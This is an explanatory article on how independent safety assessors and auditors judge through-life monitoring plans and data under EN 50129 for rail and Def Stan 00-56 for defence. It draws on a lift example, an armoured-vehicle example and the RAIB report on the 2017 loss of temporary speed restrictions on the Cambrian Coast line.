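# How independent safety assessors judge the adequacy of through-life monitoring

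## What is an independent assessor asked to judge about monitoring?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) explains that UK law requires many sectors, including defence and the railways, to put this kind of justification in writing. An independent safety assessor is someone outside the project who reads the case, tests it and gives an opinion on whether it is sound. Part of that opinion concerns through-life monitoring, which means collecting, analysing and acting on information about a system in service until its owner retires it.

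Suppose the maker of a passenger lift in an office block wants to claim that the car never leaves a floor with the doors open. The evidence is a circuit drawing and test results showing that the motor has no power until the doors shut and close an electrical contact. The claim also depends on three assumptions by the maker. The first is that the contact sticks closed, which would let the car move with the doors open, no more than once in a million door closings. The others are that a mechanic cleans and adjusts the doors every month, and that tenants use the lift for people, not pallets of tiles.

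### Claims that only service can confirm

Drawings and tests can establish how the circuit works before anyone rides in the lift, but not whether the assumptions are correct. Suppose the lift makes 300 trips a day. Its doors then close about 110,000 times a year and take about nine years to reach a million closures. A test rig can work a door much faster, but doors on a rig do not collect dust or take knocks from trolleys. Five hundred such lifts in real buildings close their doors about 55 million times a year, so if the assumed rate of one stuck contact per million closures is right, the maker should expect about 55 a year. Two hundred would be strong evidence that the assumed rate is too low.

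Maintenance and use are even harder to establish in advance, because no factory test can show whether mechanics will come every month, whether they will do the job properly, or what tenants will load into the car.

Most safety cases combine claims that an assessor can check before service with claims about what people will do later. Froome sets out a typical top-level argument in four parts: the safety requirements capture what "safe" means, the system meets them, the supplier and the users will keep it safe over its lifetime, and the assumptions behind the case are valid. An assessor can check the requirements and the design before service with documents and analysis. The promise of lifetime safety and many of the assumptions depend on later actions, so an assessor who gives an opinion before service takes them partly on trust. Froome adds that many safety cases leave their argument implicit.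 The assessor then has to reconstruct it before asking which claims depend on monitoring.

### The plan, the data and the response

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Part 1 of the British standard Def Stan 00-56, breaks monitoring into separate duties. A contractor that supports a system in service must define and run a process for collecting and analysing safety data, and review the safety case against those data. It must then decide which findings call for remedial action, agree that action with the Ministry and carry out its share. An assessor can be asked about any of these duties, and a favourable answer on one does not show that the others are met.

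Before service, only the monitoring plan exists, but an assessor can still ask, for example, which events the mechanics will record. The assessor can also ask whether the monthly visit includes a check for a stuck contact, which causes no symptom as long as the doors close properly. Other questions are who compares the count with the one-in-a-million assumption, and how high the count must go before that person acts.

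An assessor cannot tell from the plan whether anyone follows it. Suppose the lift maker's plan is excellent, but after a year the log for all 500 lifts shows no stuck contacts, when about 55 would be expected at the assumed rate. The contact may be far more reliable than its maker thought, or the mechanics may have been ticking the box without making the check. The plan is the same in both cases, so the assessor has to look at the records and at how people made them.

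The Ministry expects much of the analysis of in-service data to need operational or engineering judgement as well as statistics. It also warns that systems with machine-learning components may produce very large amounts of data, and that when a system operates remotely it may not be obvious whether an incident has happened. For such systems it regards automated logging and analysis as vital. Safety engineers use the term counter-evidence for information suggesting that a system might not meet its safety requirements. Monitoring that could never produce counter-evidence gives the safety case very little support.

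Good data do not guarantee a response either. The lift mechanics might log 200 stuck contacts in a database that only the spare-parts department reads. Or an engineer might notice the figure and recommend a new contact, but the building owners might refuse to pay for it. In defence, the Ministry's standard acknowledges that the Ministry may likewise decline a change out of operational necessity, even where safety suffers. Somebody also has to correct the safety case when service shows an assumption to be false. The Ministry notes that this costs money, and that leaving the case uncorrected makes the argument less accurate and can lead to a wrong estimate of the risk.

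Jovicic, an official at the EU's railway agency, similarly separates plans from conduct. In the *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, he tells assessment bodies to examine "what is written in the proposer's plans" and then "what is actually done by the proposer". The proposer is the company that wants to change the railway. If another body has already certified the company's processes, the assessment body does not assess them again, but it must still check what the company does with them. His subject is how companies manage the risks of a change, and monitoring is only a minor part of it. The same reasoning applies to monitoring, though, because certifying a plan does not show that the company follows it.

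Timing also limits what the assessor can judge. Jovicic says the EU assessment body finishes its work when it delivers its report. An opinion given before the change enters service can therefore cover only the monitoring plan. The terms of the appointment determine whether an assessor sees the monitoring data or the response to it.

### Audit, assessment, certification and regulation

An audit checks whether work was done according to the plan. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety policy *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) describes it as a documented process for determining how far an organisation complies with agreed standards, procedures and law. An organisation can audit itself or be audited by others, according to the ISO definition in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*.

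Assessment goes further than audit. The *Code of practice for independent safety assessors (ISAs)*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, defines assessment as judging whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. The IET's *What is independent safety assurance* lists audit as one of the means of assessment, alongside document review and additional analysis by the assessor.

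For the lift, an auditor would ask whether the mechanic came every month, as the plan says, while an assessor would ask whether once a month is often enough. The mechanic's perfect attendance is almost no evidence that monthly visits are sufficient. Froome's reason is that safety is a property of the equipment, and a well-run process is only indirect evidence of it. He describes a contractor who might refuse to hand over the data behind a claimed failure rate because analysing data is not an audit task. Froome argues that the contractor should supply the data if the assessor judges them essential to the safety argument. This matters for monitoring because an assessor confined to audit could confirm that a company collects failure data every week and never learn what the data show.

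The terms for this role are inconsistent, largely because of defence. Froome, a principal drafter of the 1991 interim version of Def Stan 00-56, recalls that the drafters first called the role "independent safety assessor". A steering committee changed "assessor" to "auditor" late in the drafting, and people have argued about the scope of the job ever since. Guidance from DE&S (2011), the Ministry's equipment and support organisation, treats the two titles as essentially the same role, but there are exceptions even within defence. In the Ministry's nuclear work, for example, the auditor audits only processes, and other people carry out the assessment. A reader who sees "audit" in a safety report therefore needs to check what the auditor did.

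Certification and regulation also differ from independent assessment. A certifier formally states that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Jovicic classes the EU assessment body's work as inspection rather than product certification, because it relies on professional judgement about whether a system can meet its safety requirements. He contrasts this with the work of the EU's notified bodies, which check railway equipment against every requirement in a technical specification.

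An independent assessor normally lacks a regulator's legal powers. On European railways, for example, the national safety authority grants safety certificates, authorises vehicles and supervises the companies that run the trains. Froome writes that in defence the project team keeps full responsibility for safety and may overrule the auditor, though DE&S wants the team to record a robust justification when it does. An assessor who finds the monitoring inadequate cannot switch the system off, but can put the finding in writing and take an unresolved concern to the safety authorities.

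### Independence, and the limit on advice

Independence matters more for an assessor than for someone with a veto, because an assessor's influence comes almost entirely from the credibility of their opinion. Froome defines independence by its purpose, which is to let the assessor give an expert opinion without being vulnerable to commercial, project or other pressure. Froome adds that a searching assessment should help the assessor's career, not harm it. Standards usually define independence by organisational structure, requiring a separate person, department or company. DE&S considers it highly desirable that the auditor comes from an organisation wholly separate from the contractor, but it can accept a sister company, or a department independent of the project up to board level.

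An assessor who works for a separate employer still faces some pressure, because the project generally hires the assessor and pays for the work. Froome warns that an assessor may hold back on a safety issue for fear of annoying the client, and that a client may keep an ineffective assessor for fear of seeming to interfere. He suggests that the client measure the assessor's performance by how much of the safety argument the assessor has covered. This is sensible, but it does not address the assessor's wish to win the next contract.

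Requiring independence can also reduce the expertise available. A contractor may reasonably refuse an assessor from a competitor, since no confidentiality agreement can make that person forget what they have learned, and Froome concedes that the remaining candidates may know the field less well. Jovicic accepts in-house assessors for some specialised railway work because outside experts are scarce, provided that they are independent of the system under assessment. This trade-off matters for monitoring because someone who has never worked with lift doors may not realise that a stuck contact can go unnoticed for months.

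An assessor can also lose independence by helping the contractor. Contractors often ask the assessor to rewrite a section that the assessor has found unsatisfactory. Froome says the assessor must decline, because whoever rewrites part of the argument comes to own it. DE&S similarly says that an auditor who gives specific advice has a stake in its success. Accountants call this a self-review threat. *2025 Code of Ethics and auditor independence*, from the ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, summarises rules under which a firm may not sell a public-interest audit client any non-assurance service that might create such a threat.

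Assessors may still give general advice, which DE&S defines as advice that would suit any broadly similar project. Jovicic allows guidance on how to interpret a standard, on good practice in safety management and on the consequences of choosing a technology. He forbids the assessor to recommend a specific mitigation for a hazard, or to choose between design or operating options. In the lift example, an assessor may tell the maker that the plan has no way to find a stuck contact, and may point to published guidance on inspection. The assessor should not write the mechanic's checklist or set the number of failures that triggers a recall. If that number later proved too high, the assessor would be judging their own work.

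The boundary between assessment and advice is less clear in practice. An assessor who rejects a plan has to explain why, as Froome says, and explaining precisely what is missing comes close to specifying what to add. DE&S recommends that projects needing detailed safety advice hire separate consultants for it. This costs more, but it leaves the assessor free to criticise the advice.

### Three regimes

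Safety-related electronic railway signalling in Europe follows the standard EN 50129. The rail assessor, who is outside the project, reviews the supplier's safety case. EU law separately requires an assessment body for all significant changes to the railway, not only those to signalling. One organisation can fill both roles if it has the necessary competence and either accreditation or recognition.

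The UK defence standard Def Stan 00-56 sets safety requirements for contractors that supply products, services or systems to the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry may appoint an Independent Safety Auditor, here called the defence auditor, who both audits and assesses. The defence auditor can examine the Ministry's project team as well as the contractor.

The standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The automotive assessor is the person or team that carries out a functional safety assessment under it. When Froome wrote in 2005, six years before the standard's first edition, carmakers did not have to use an independent assessor, and those that did saw it as protection for themselves.

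## How does a rail assessor judge monitoring under EN 50129?

EN 50129 sets out the evidence that a supplier of electronic signalling must present before a railway accepts the system. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes it, and national standards bodies adopt it under their own names. Almost all the evidence dates from before the first train runs, so the rail assessor usually judges a plan for monitoring, with few or no results to examine.

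### Which edition applies

CENELEC approved a new edition of EN 50129 on 20 April 2026, and BSI published the British version on 31 May, according to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026). National bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt the new edition and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. BSI will withdraw its 2018 edition on that last date, so an assessor may meet either edition until then.

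Some countries have moved sooner. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists the older edition as withdrawn from 2 June 2026 (EVS, 2018). Until the EU amends its list of recognised standards, however, the older edition still carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a system built to it meets the matching requirements of the EU's railway interoperability directive. The catalogue entry for the new edition lists no directive (EVS, 2026). A supplier in Estonia may therefore have a legal reason to keep using the withdrawn edition.

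Signalling often stays in use for decades, and the new edition does not necessarily apply to systems that a railway accepted before the withdrawal date. It does apply to later modifications of those systems, as far as is reasonably practicable. BSI notes that the new and old parts of a partly modified system may comply with different editions.

Little seems to have changed for assessment. The foreword lists revisions on safety qualification tests, software tools, cybersecurity, insulation and the least demanding class of safety functions, but none on independent assessment or monitoring in service. The most relevant revision is the one on safety qualification tests, because these trials of the system under operating conditions can give an assessor a little evidence from something close to real service.

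The full text of EN 50129 is available only for purchase. A free preview from the Slovak standards office, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), shows every clause heading, and the November 2024 draft in CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) gives many of the definitions. The detailed requirements are not available for free.

### What the assessor has to decide

The draft takes its definition of independent safety assessment from EN 50126-1, the companion standard on the life cycle of railway systems. The assessor must determine whether the system meets its specified safety requirements and judge whether it is fit for its intended purpose in relation to safety.

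The judgement of fitness matters a great deal for monitoring. Suppose a supplier is required to send the operator a monthly failure report. The supplier could meet that requirement with reports that count blown fuses but leave out software restarts. An assessor could still object that nobody would learn about the failures that threaten safety.

EN 50126-1 divides a system's life into twelve phases. The first three cover the concept, system definition and risk analysis. Phase 4 is the specification of requirements, and phases 5 to 9 cover design, manufacture, integration and validation. The railway accepts the system in phase 10. Phase 11 is operation, maintenance and performance monitoring, and phase 12 is decommissioning.

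EN 50129 applies to all twelve life-cycle phases but focuses on phases 4 to 10. The 2018 edition focused on phases 5 to 10, so the revision added phase 4 but no phases after acceptance (phase 10). In the contents list, the clause on operation, maintenance and performance monitoring shares a single page with the clauses on modification and decommissioning, while the annex on how hardware components fail takes up 19 pages. The diagram of which roles must be independent also covers only phases 5 to 10.

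CENELEC intends the safety justification to cover the whole life of the system. According to its introduction, the standard specifies the work to complete before acceptance and "additional planned activities" for afterwards, which exist only as plans at the time of acceptance.

An assessor may have some service data if the same product already runs on another railway. EN 50129 has a clause on such pre-existing items. The data are useful only if the other railway uses the product in the same way, which is hard to establish.

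### From hazard log to maintenance plan

An axle counter, for example, counts axles past a sensor at each end of a section of track and reports the section clear when as many axles have left as entered. If a loose sensor at the entry misses two of a train's eight axles, the device will report the section clear once six axles have left, although the last two are still inside. The supplier's safety case assumes that a technician checks the sensor mountings every six months.

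The loose sensor should appear in the hazard log, which the draft defines as the document recording hazards, decisions, solutions and their implementation status. The supplier's solution is the six-monthly check, but somebody else will have to do it. An assessor should therefore be suspicious if the log marks the hazard as closed because the supplier has put a sentence in the manual, since the hazard is still there and the supplier is no longer the one controlling it.

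The supplier passes on the check as a safety-related application condition, which a safety case places on whoever installs, operates or maintains the system. EN 50129 has a clause on managing these conditions and an example template for recording them. The wording of a condition affects how much anyone can learn from the checks later. "Check the mounting every six months" will produce only ticks, whereas "Measure how tight the bolts are, record the figure and report any below the limit to the supplier" will produce data that could show that six months is too long between checks.

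The standard also calls for a safety operation and maintenance plan. An assessor can check whether the plan has a matching task for each condition, with a frequency and someone assigned to do it. The assessor can also ask who reads the results. If technicians tighten a loose bolt without reporting it, that sensor will stay safe, but evidence that bolts are loosening faster than the supplier assumed will be lost.

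The clause on performance monitoring applies once trains are running, when the main responsibility lies with the body accountable for operating the railway, which the standard calls the railway duty holder. CENELEC notes that several bodies may share this accountability, such as an owner, an operator and a maintainer. In the example, the maintainer finds the loose bolts, the operator sees the delayed trains, and only the supplier knows what failure rate the safety case assumed. The assessor needs to find out whether the three will share and compare this information.

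### How a condition reaches the operator

A signalling project usually has more than one safety case, and conditions pass between them. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes three types in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), its report on a failure in Wales. A generic product safety case covers a reusable product, such as an axle counter. A generic application safety case covers a set of products working together in one type of use. A specific application safety case covers a single installation.

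The product case states the conditions under which the product meets its safety target. Whoever writes the next case must either show that the project meets each condition or pass it on. The specific application case is the last safety case, so any condition still open there falls on the people who run and maintain the line.

Regulation 402/2013, the EU law on assessing the risks of changes to the railway, governs this handover. A company that cannot control a hazard alone must report it to a company that can help. The sender may record the hazard as controlled only when the receiver has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. After acceptance, the company operating the system keeps the hazard record up to date as part of its safety management system.

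Sending the operator a list of conditions therefore does not show that the operator has accepted them. A signature accepting the whole system does not show this either, because the signatory may not have read every condition. Better evidence is the operator's own evaluation of the hazard, together with a maintenance instruction that repeats the condition and names the post responsible. The assessor can also ask whether the maintenance budget covers the work. If the operator has technicians for only one check a year, it cannot meet a condition that requires a check every six months, even if it has formally accepted it.

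If the supplier has misunderstood how the system fails, a condition may do nothing for safety even when the operator accepts and obeys it, as happened on the Cambrian line.

### The EU assessment body

Regulation 402/2013 also creates the EU assessment body. It checks whether the company proposing a significant change has followed the risk management process and whether the results are suitable, then reports on whether the changed system can meet its safety requirements. The company itself decides whether a change is significant, and Jovicic notes that reviewing this decision is not part of the assessment body's job. If the company wrongly classes a change as not significant, an assessment body may therefore never be involved.

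The rail assessor does similar work to the EU assessment body but has a different legal position. The role appears only in the standards, not in EU railway law. The standards require the assessor to be competent and independent, but Jovicic points out that they do not require the assessor to prove either to an authority. The EU assessment body must prove both, through accreditation or recognition. For the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds from the driver's cab, EU rules explicitly require the assessment body instead of a rail assessor.

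Ricardo's *Safety Management* says the assessment body will almost always act as rail assessor too, and will assess the risk process and the safety case together. Ricardo sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the arrangement, but it is also well placed to know what clients buy. A team that reads both sets of documents can at least notice when a condition in the supplier's safety case is missing from the operator's hazard record.

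EU law also limits repeat assessment. Once an assessment body has reviewed a system and a railway has accepted it, others must recognise the result if they use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and apply equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. A new assessment then covers only the differences, which saves a great deal of work but requires someone to identify every difference that matters.

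### Who checks monitoring after acceptance

After acceptance, when the EU assessment body has finished its work, the railway companies have the main duty to monitor. Regulation 1078/2012 requires train operators, infrastructure managers and the companies in charge of maintaining vehicles to check whether their safety measures work. They must set priorities, collect and analyse information, correct unacceptable shortcomings and check whether the corrections worked. If they find a safety risk from defective equipment, they must tell the other parties involved so that those parties can act.

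Train operators and infrastructure managers report on their monitoring in annual safety reports to the national safety authority, which checks whether their safety management systems are effective. But the authority supervises whole companies, each with thousands of assets, and may never examine whether technicians are checking the mountings of one type of axle counter.

The assessor knew the safety case in detail but left before there were any monitoring data. The authority can demand the data but may not know which assumptions to check against them. A later modification may bring an assessor back, but a railway that wants an independent opinion on the monitoring results before then will usually have to commission one.

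### What failed on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, and a screen in the cab shows both to the driver.

Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal. A server called GEST passes them to the radio block centre, which sends them to the trains. In October 2017 there were seven restrictions, all near level crossings on the coastal part of the route, where people needed more time to see a train coming.

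The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but it lost the temporary ones. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year when its software could not resolve a situation, and GEST then sent the temporary limits again. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had designed GEST only to safety integrity level 2. The specification required level 4, the highest level, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

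To fill the gap, Ansaldo STS relied on signallers to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list after each restart, before letting trains run. This check worked much like a safety-related application condition, since the safety of the system depended on the operator's staff doing it. Safety also depended on the screen showing the restrictions that the radio block centre actually held.

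The signallers' screen could show restrictions as active when the radio block centre did not have them. One part of the GEST software both sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the screen. That part stopped on or before 19 October 2017, probably because of a corrupted database. When the radio block centre restarted shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, it received no restrictions. The screen still showed the old ones as active, with green flags, and the signallers followed their procedure and released the trains.

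The next morning, three trains ran along the coast and their drivers reported nothing wrong. The driver of a fourth reported a fault after travelling at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction on the approach to a level crossing, but nobody was hurt.

An auditor checking whether the signallers made the comparison would have found nothing wrong. The operator had accepted the condition and written it into its procedures, and its staff followed them on the night. But nobody had established whether the comparison could detect the failure it was meant to catch.

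### What would have revealed the fault

RAIB found several signs of the fault, but none of them reached someone who was looking for it.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Why it did not help in time |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown exception" error | Briefly, on a terminal in the equipment room | Nobody normally worked there, and neither the training nor the manual mentioned the error |
| Missing entries in the GEST event log | Inside the server | Technicians did not routinely use the log, and it disappeared unless someone saved it |
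| All flags turning green together, not one by one | Signallers' screen during the restart | The procedure did not ask signallers to watch the flags return |
| "Unable to communicate" error | Signallers' screen, if anyone tried to change a restriction | Nobody needed to change one |
| No restrictions passing to the radio block centre | A separate maintenance log | The restart procedure relied on the screen alone |
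| Restrictions missing in the cab | Drivers' screens | The first three drivers did not report it |

The fault may have been present for days before it had any effect. Records show that the restrictions loaded correctly after a restart on 27 September, so GEST could have stopped working properly at any time in the following 22 days. Until the next restart, the radio block centre still held the right restrictions and sent them to every train.

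After the incident, Network Rail, which owns the line, introduced a daily check that trains were receiving the restrictions. That check would have found nothing wrong before the restart, but it could have caught the loss the next morning if someone had made it before the first train at 07:17. To find the fault earlier, Network Rail would have needed a check on GEST itself. GEST already had alarms for its links to the radio block centre and to the signallers' terminal, but none for the software between them. RAIB says monitoring this software would have prevented the loss of the restrictions.

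Network Rail also changed the restart procedure. Staff now trigger a second restart by hand, check that the restrictions have loaded, and have a colleague verify this independently in the separate maintenance log. The log does not get its information from the GEST screen, so the new check can detect the failure that the old one missed.

The restart rate was a useful figure that was available all along. Restarts were a known reliability problem, and the average time between software failures that disrupted trains was less than a third of the target. Network Rail reported that most of these failures were not unsafe in themselves, but every restart wiped the temporary restrictions and left safety dependent on the signallers' check. At 10 to 12 restarts a year, this would have happened roughly 70 times between the opening of the system in March 2011 and the incident. An assessor who read the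 restart figures only as a measure of delay would have missed how often safety depended on that check.

### What the rail assessor did

The rail assessor was Lloyd's Register Rail, later part of Ricardo. The safety argument for GEST relied on work for the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, which was to use a similar version. Lloyd's Register Rail had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version, and it raised this at its most serious level.

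Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case, because the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for one. The company instead supplied SNCF's comments on a safety document for the whole French system. Five of the comments concerned GEST, and the French project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this as evidence of independent assessment and closed its observation.

But the French system was still in development. Its signallers had no GEST terminal of their own, so after a restart they would have had to ask maintenance staff to check the restrictions. To avoid this, the project changed the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions through a restart. The change also removed from the French system the danger that remained on the Cambrian line. It was made after the Cambrian system was approved, and neither Network Rail nor the assessor knew about it. Ansaldo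 STS could have made the same change in Wales but thought the signallers' check was enough.

RAIB says only that Network Rail's review panel might have demanded further assurance if Lloyd's Register Rail had asked for more evidence or left the observation open. It also criticised the supplier's hazard analysis and testing, and Network Rail's own review. The written requirements did not specify that the restrictions shown on the signallers' screen had to reach it by a separate route, and nobody had asked the assessor to examine those requirements critically.

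RAIB reminds assessors to take extra care when a safety argument relies on an earlier project that did not follow EN 50126-1, and to check that the earlier use was comparable. It also reminds them to find out how thorough someone else's review was before relying on it. Ricardo told RAIB that it now checks more systematically that the assumptions behind a system's safety are written down.

These criticisms concern how the assessor handled design evidence. RAIB does not discuss whether Lloyd's Register Rail assessed the plans for monitoring. But an assessor can ask where the on-screen information for any in-service check by people comes from, and whether one fault could disable both the function and the check on it. Asking this about the signallers' check, and tracing the information through the software, could have exposed the weakness before the line opened.

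### Learning from failures in service

RAIB found weaknesses in how the industry collected failure data. In 2008 the industry had introduced a standard form for reporting signalling failures, but the section for the new European system had no failure categories because nobody had enough experience to write them. The section was still blank when a new standard replaced the old one in 2016. Network Rail said it was managing the Cambrian defects locally with a more detailed process. But RAIB found no evidence of a formal process for analysing reports made under the national standard, or for using the lessons when buying new systems.

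To get trains running again after the incident, a technician and a support engineer from Ansaldo STS cleared the database and let the GEST event log be overwritten, which destroyed evidence. Neither company had told them what to save, and they had not found those records useful before. As a result, RAIB could identify database corruption only as the probable cause. An assessor reviewing a monitoring plan can ask what data staff must save before they restart a failed system, because staff will be under the most pressure to restore service when those data are most valuable.

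RAIB made five recommendations in December 2019. A year later, a letter from ORR, the British rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020), listed only the review of the supplier's safety processes as implemented. ORR did not report until March 2024, in a letter from Stewart (2024) with the same title, that the recommendations on learning from failures and on a technical fix for the Cambrian system were closed.

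## How does a defence auditor judge monitoring under Def Stan 00-56?

A rail assessor's work usually ends when the railway accepts the system, but the UK Ministry of Defence can keep a defence auditor under contract while equipment is in service. The auditor may therefore see the monitoring results as well as the plan. Part 1 of Def Stan 00-56 has a chapter on safety in service, and an auditor can check a contractor against each duty in it.

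Part 1 appears to be at Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023. The Ministry of Defence issued companion guidance, Part 2, on the same date. The main change in Issue 8 was to turn every "should" requirement into "shall". The Ministry did this to avoid commercial ambiguity, and a contractor can no longer argue that one of these clauses is only a recommendation.

The contractor can still agree with the Ministry to drop or replace clauses, which is known as tailoring, and a compliance matrix records the result. The standard also binds only contractors, not the Ministry, so if a contractor needs data from an army unit, the contract has to provide for them. An auditor should therefore read the contract and the matrix before criticising the monitoring.

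Suppose a contractor supplies 200 armoured vehicles to the army and supports them in service. Its safety case assumes that each vehicle covers 3,000 km a year and that a brake hose leaks once every 100,000 km. The fleet would then cover 600,000 km a year and have about six leaks. The contractor has the drawings and the leak-rate calculation, but the army has the drivers, the odometers and most of the workshops.

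### How the assessor became an auditor

Froome and Robin Bloomfield wrote the 1991 interim standard at Adelard, a safety consultancy, for the Ministry's submarine directorate. They based the auditor's role on a department of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned electricity company, whose work they knew from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. That department reviewed safety independently of the people who ran the power stations and dealt with the nuclear regulator. Defence had no statutory safety regulator, so Froome and Bloomfield wanted the auditor to do part of a regulator's job as well.

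The steering committee then changed "assessor" to "auditor", and many people took the job to be checking paperwork against a plan. A working group of two professional bodies later had to investigate what the auditors did, and concluded that the role was likely to combine auditing, document review and additional analysis. The Safety Management Offices Group's *Guidance for Integrated Project Teams for Use in Contracting* (2004) told the Ministry's project teams that traditional auditing is only a fairly small part of the work.

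The abbreviation ISA also caused confusion, because some projects had both an Independent Safety Auditor and an Independent Safety Adviser, who did different jobs. In 2011 DE&S recommended writing "Independent Safety Auditor" in full.

Under Issue 8 the Ministry appoints the auditor, which used to be the contractor's job. In 1991 Froome and his colleagues expected the contractor to choose the auditor, because Crown Immunity still protected the Ministry from prosecution and people saw safety largely as the contractor's responsibility. By 2004 the immunity had gone and the Ministry's project team usually chose the auditor, although it could tell the contractor to do it instead.

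Under Def Stan 00-56, the auditor assesses as well as audits, judging whether safety activities follow the plan, work in practice and suit their objectives, and whether their outputs are "correct, valid and fit for purpose". The Ministry has revised the standard several times since 1991, including Issue 2 in 1996 and Issue 4 in 2007, but the definition of the auditor has barely changed since Issue 3 in 2004.

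### The contractor's own auditor

The contractor must also appoint its own safety auditor, who can be an employee or an outsider but must be independent of the parts of the business being audited. The auditor checks that the contractor has carried out its safety management plan, which sets out who will do which safety work, when and how. Audits must also cover subcontractors.

The defence auditor can use the contractor's audits as a baseline and take a wider role, which includes judging whether the plan is appropriate. In the vehicle example, the plan might promise a review of brake failures every January. The contractor's auditor would look for the minutes of that meeting. The defence auditor could ask whether one review a year is enough when half the fleet is about to deploy to a desert.

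The Ministry need not appoint a defence auditor for every project, and clause 8.3 gives the auditor a right of access only "if one is appointed". In 2004 the rules varied by sector. Ships needed an independent endorsement of the safety case, while for land equipment the Ministry only strongly recommended an auditor. For aircraft it required one for higher-risk systems and considered one desirable for others that were novel or complex. Without a defence auditor, the contractor's own auditor may confirm that everyone followed the monitoring plan, but there might be nobody independent of the contractor to assess whether the plan was adequate.

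### What the auditor can see

Clause 8.3 requires the contractor to allow the defence auditor "reasonable access to the information set". The information set is all the safety-relevant data that the contractor holds, usually in a mixture of documents, databases and spreadsheets. The safety case must draw its evidence from this set. The Ministry of Defence wants the set to be complete enough for someone to review and repeat the safety-relevant design and analysis work. For the brake hoses, the auditor should be able to obtain the test data and redo the calculation, rather than rely on a report that only states the leak rate.

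Much of the information set never goes to the Ministry, because the contract determines what the contractor delivers, and that may be only a report summarising the safety case. An auditor who reads only the report sees only what the contractor chose to include. Clause 8.3 covers the whole information set, including failure records left out of the safety case. Under a note to the standard, contractors should assume that an auditor will need the data used as evidence for the safety case. A contractor could read this note too narrowly and hand over only data that support its argument.

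The standard's glossary defines the information set in terms of design and analysis, so it is less obvious that the set includes in-service data. But contractors must normally keep with the information set any data that the standard requires them to record or document, and clause 12.2 requires them to document safety-relevant in-service data. An auditor therefore has a good argument for seeing the contractor's records of brake leaks.

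The standard does not define "reasonable". If a restriction such as a foreign export control prevents access, the contractor must tell the Ministry as early as possible. The parties then look for a way to allow access, such as a non-disclosure agreement.

The army's own records are a bigger problem, since clause 8.3 applies only to the contractor. DE&S suggests that the auditor's statement of work list every organisation the auditor will examine, including the military users. It warns that the auditor has authority to enter other companies only if the contract provides for it. If the project team leaves the users off the list, the auditor may be able to check how the contractor analyses brake leaks but not whether drivers report them.

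### Testing the in-service duties

Clause 11.6 covers changes to equipment in service. The contractor must watch for changes that could harm safety, notify the people affected and, where practicable, recommend a way to control the risk. But it only has to monitor changes that are visible to it. For example, army workshops might bolt extra armour to the vehicles, which adds two tonnes and makes the brakes run hotter. If nobody tells the contractor, it has probably not breached this clause by missing the change.

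The Ministry of Defence tries to narrow this gap by making the two sides agree on monitoring channels and record them in the safety management plan. It also requires the contractor to record the configuration of each vehicle, not just of the model. An auditor can test both requirements by choosing a vehicle at an army base and comparing it with the contractor's record. If the vehicle has extra armour that the record does not show, the channels are not working.

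Clause 12.1 covers equipment that works together. If the vehicles tow another company's trailers, the contractor must share in-service data, or analysis of it, with the people responsible for the trailers where this might help them diagnose a problem or choose a remedy. The auditor can ask those people what they have received.

Clause 12.2 contains most of the monitoring duties. The contractor must collect data on training, staffing and logistics as well as the equipment, and the data may include figures on use, accidents, failures and human errors. When it reviews the safety case against this data, the contractor must look for differences between actual operation and what the case predicted or assumed.

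Suppose the contractor's records show 12 brake leaks in a year instead of six. The hoses may be leaking twice as often per kilometre as the safety case assumes, or they may be leaking at the assumed rate while the army drives the vehicles twice as far. The contractor might need a better hose in the first case and more frequent inspections in the second. It can tell which case applies only if it has the distances driven as well as the number of leaks, so an auditor who finds a detailed failure database but no odometer readings should object.

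The contractor must analyse individual events and longer-term trends. One leak might show that a hose rubs against a bracket, but several years of records would be needed to show that the rubber is ageing faster than expected. The contractor must also collect near-miss reports and comparable data from other operations where it can get them. It has to set up or connect to a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to manage this work. The auditor can follow a few failures through the system to see whether anyone found the cause.

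Clause 12.3 covers remedial action. The safety committee, which includes both sides, sets the priorities. An auditor can check how long agreed actions have been open and whether they worked. If a new hose was supposed to halve the leaks, the next year's records should show it. The contractor must also remove temporary modifications once a permanent solution is in place, and an auditor can check this on the vehicles.

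Before accepting that monitoring controls a hazard, the auditor can ask why the contractor did not choose a measure that the standard ranks higher. The standard ranks monitoring last among ways of reducing risk, below eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. For example, a second brake circuit would protect the crew when a hose leaks, but a leak database helps only if somebody acts in time. If a contractor does use a monitoring system to control a hazard, the standard's notes call for an agreed process that settles who owns, retrieves and analyses the data.

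### Looking for counter-evidence

Clause 9.10 requires systems engineering activities that are "capable of detecting counter-evidence". The contractor must also record in its safety management plan the most effective methods for showing that it has met the safety requirements, or for providing evidence that it has not.

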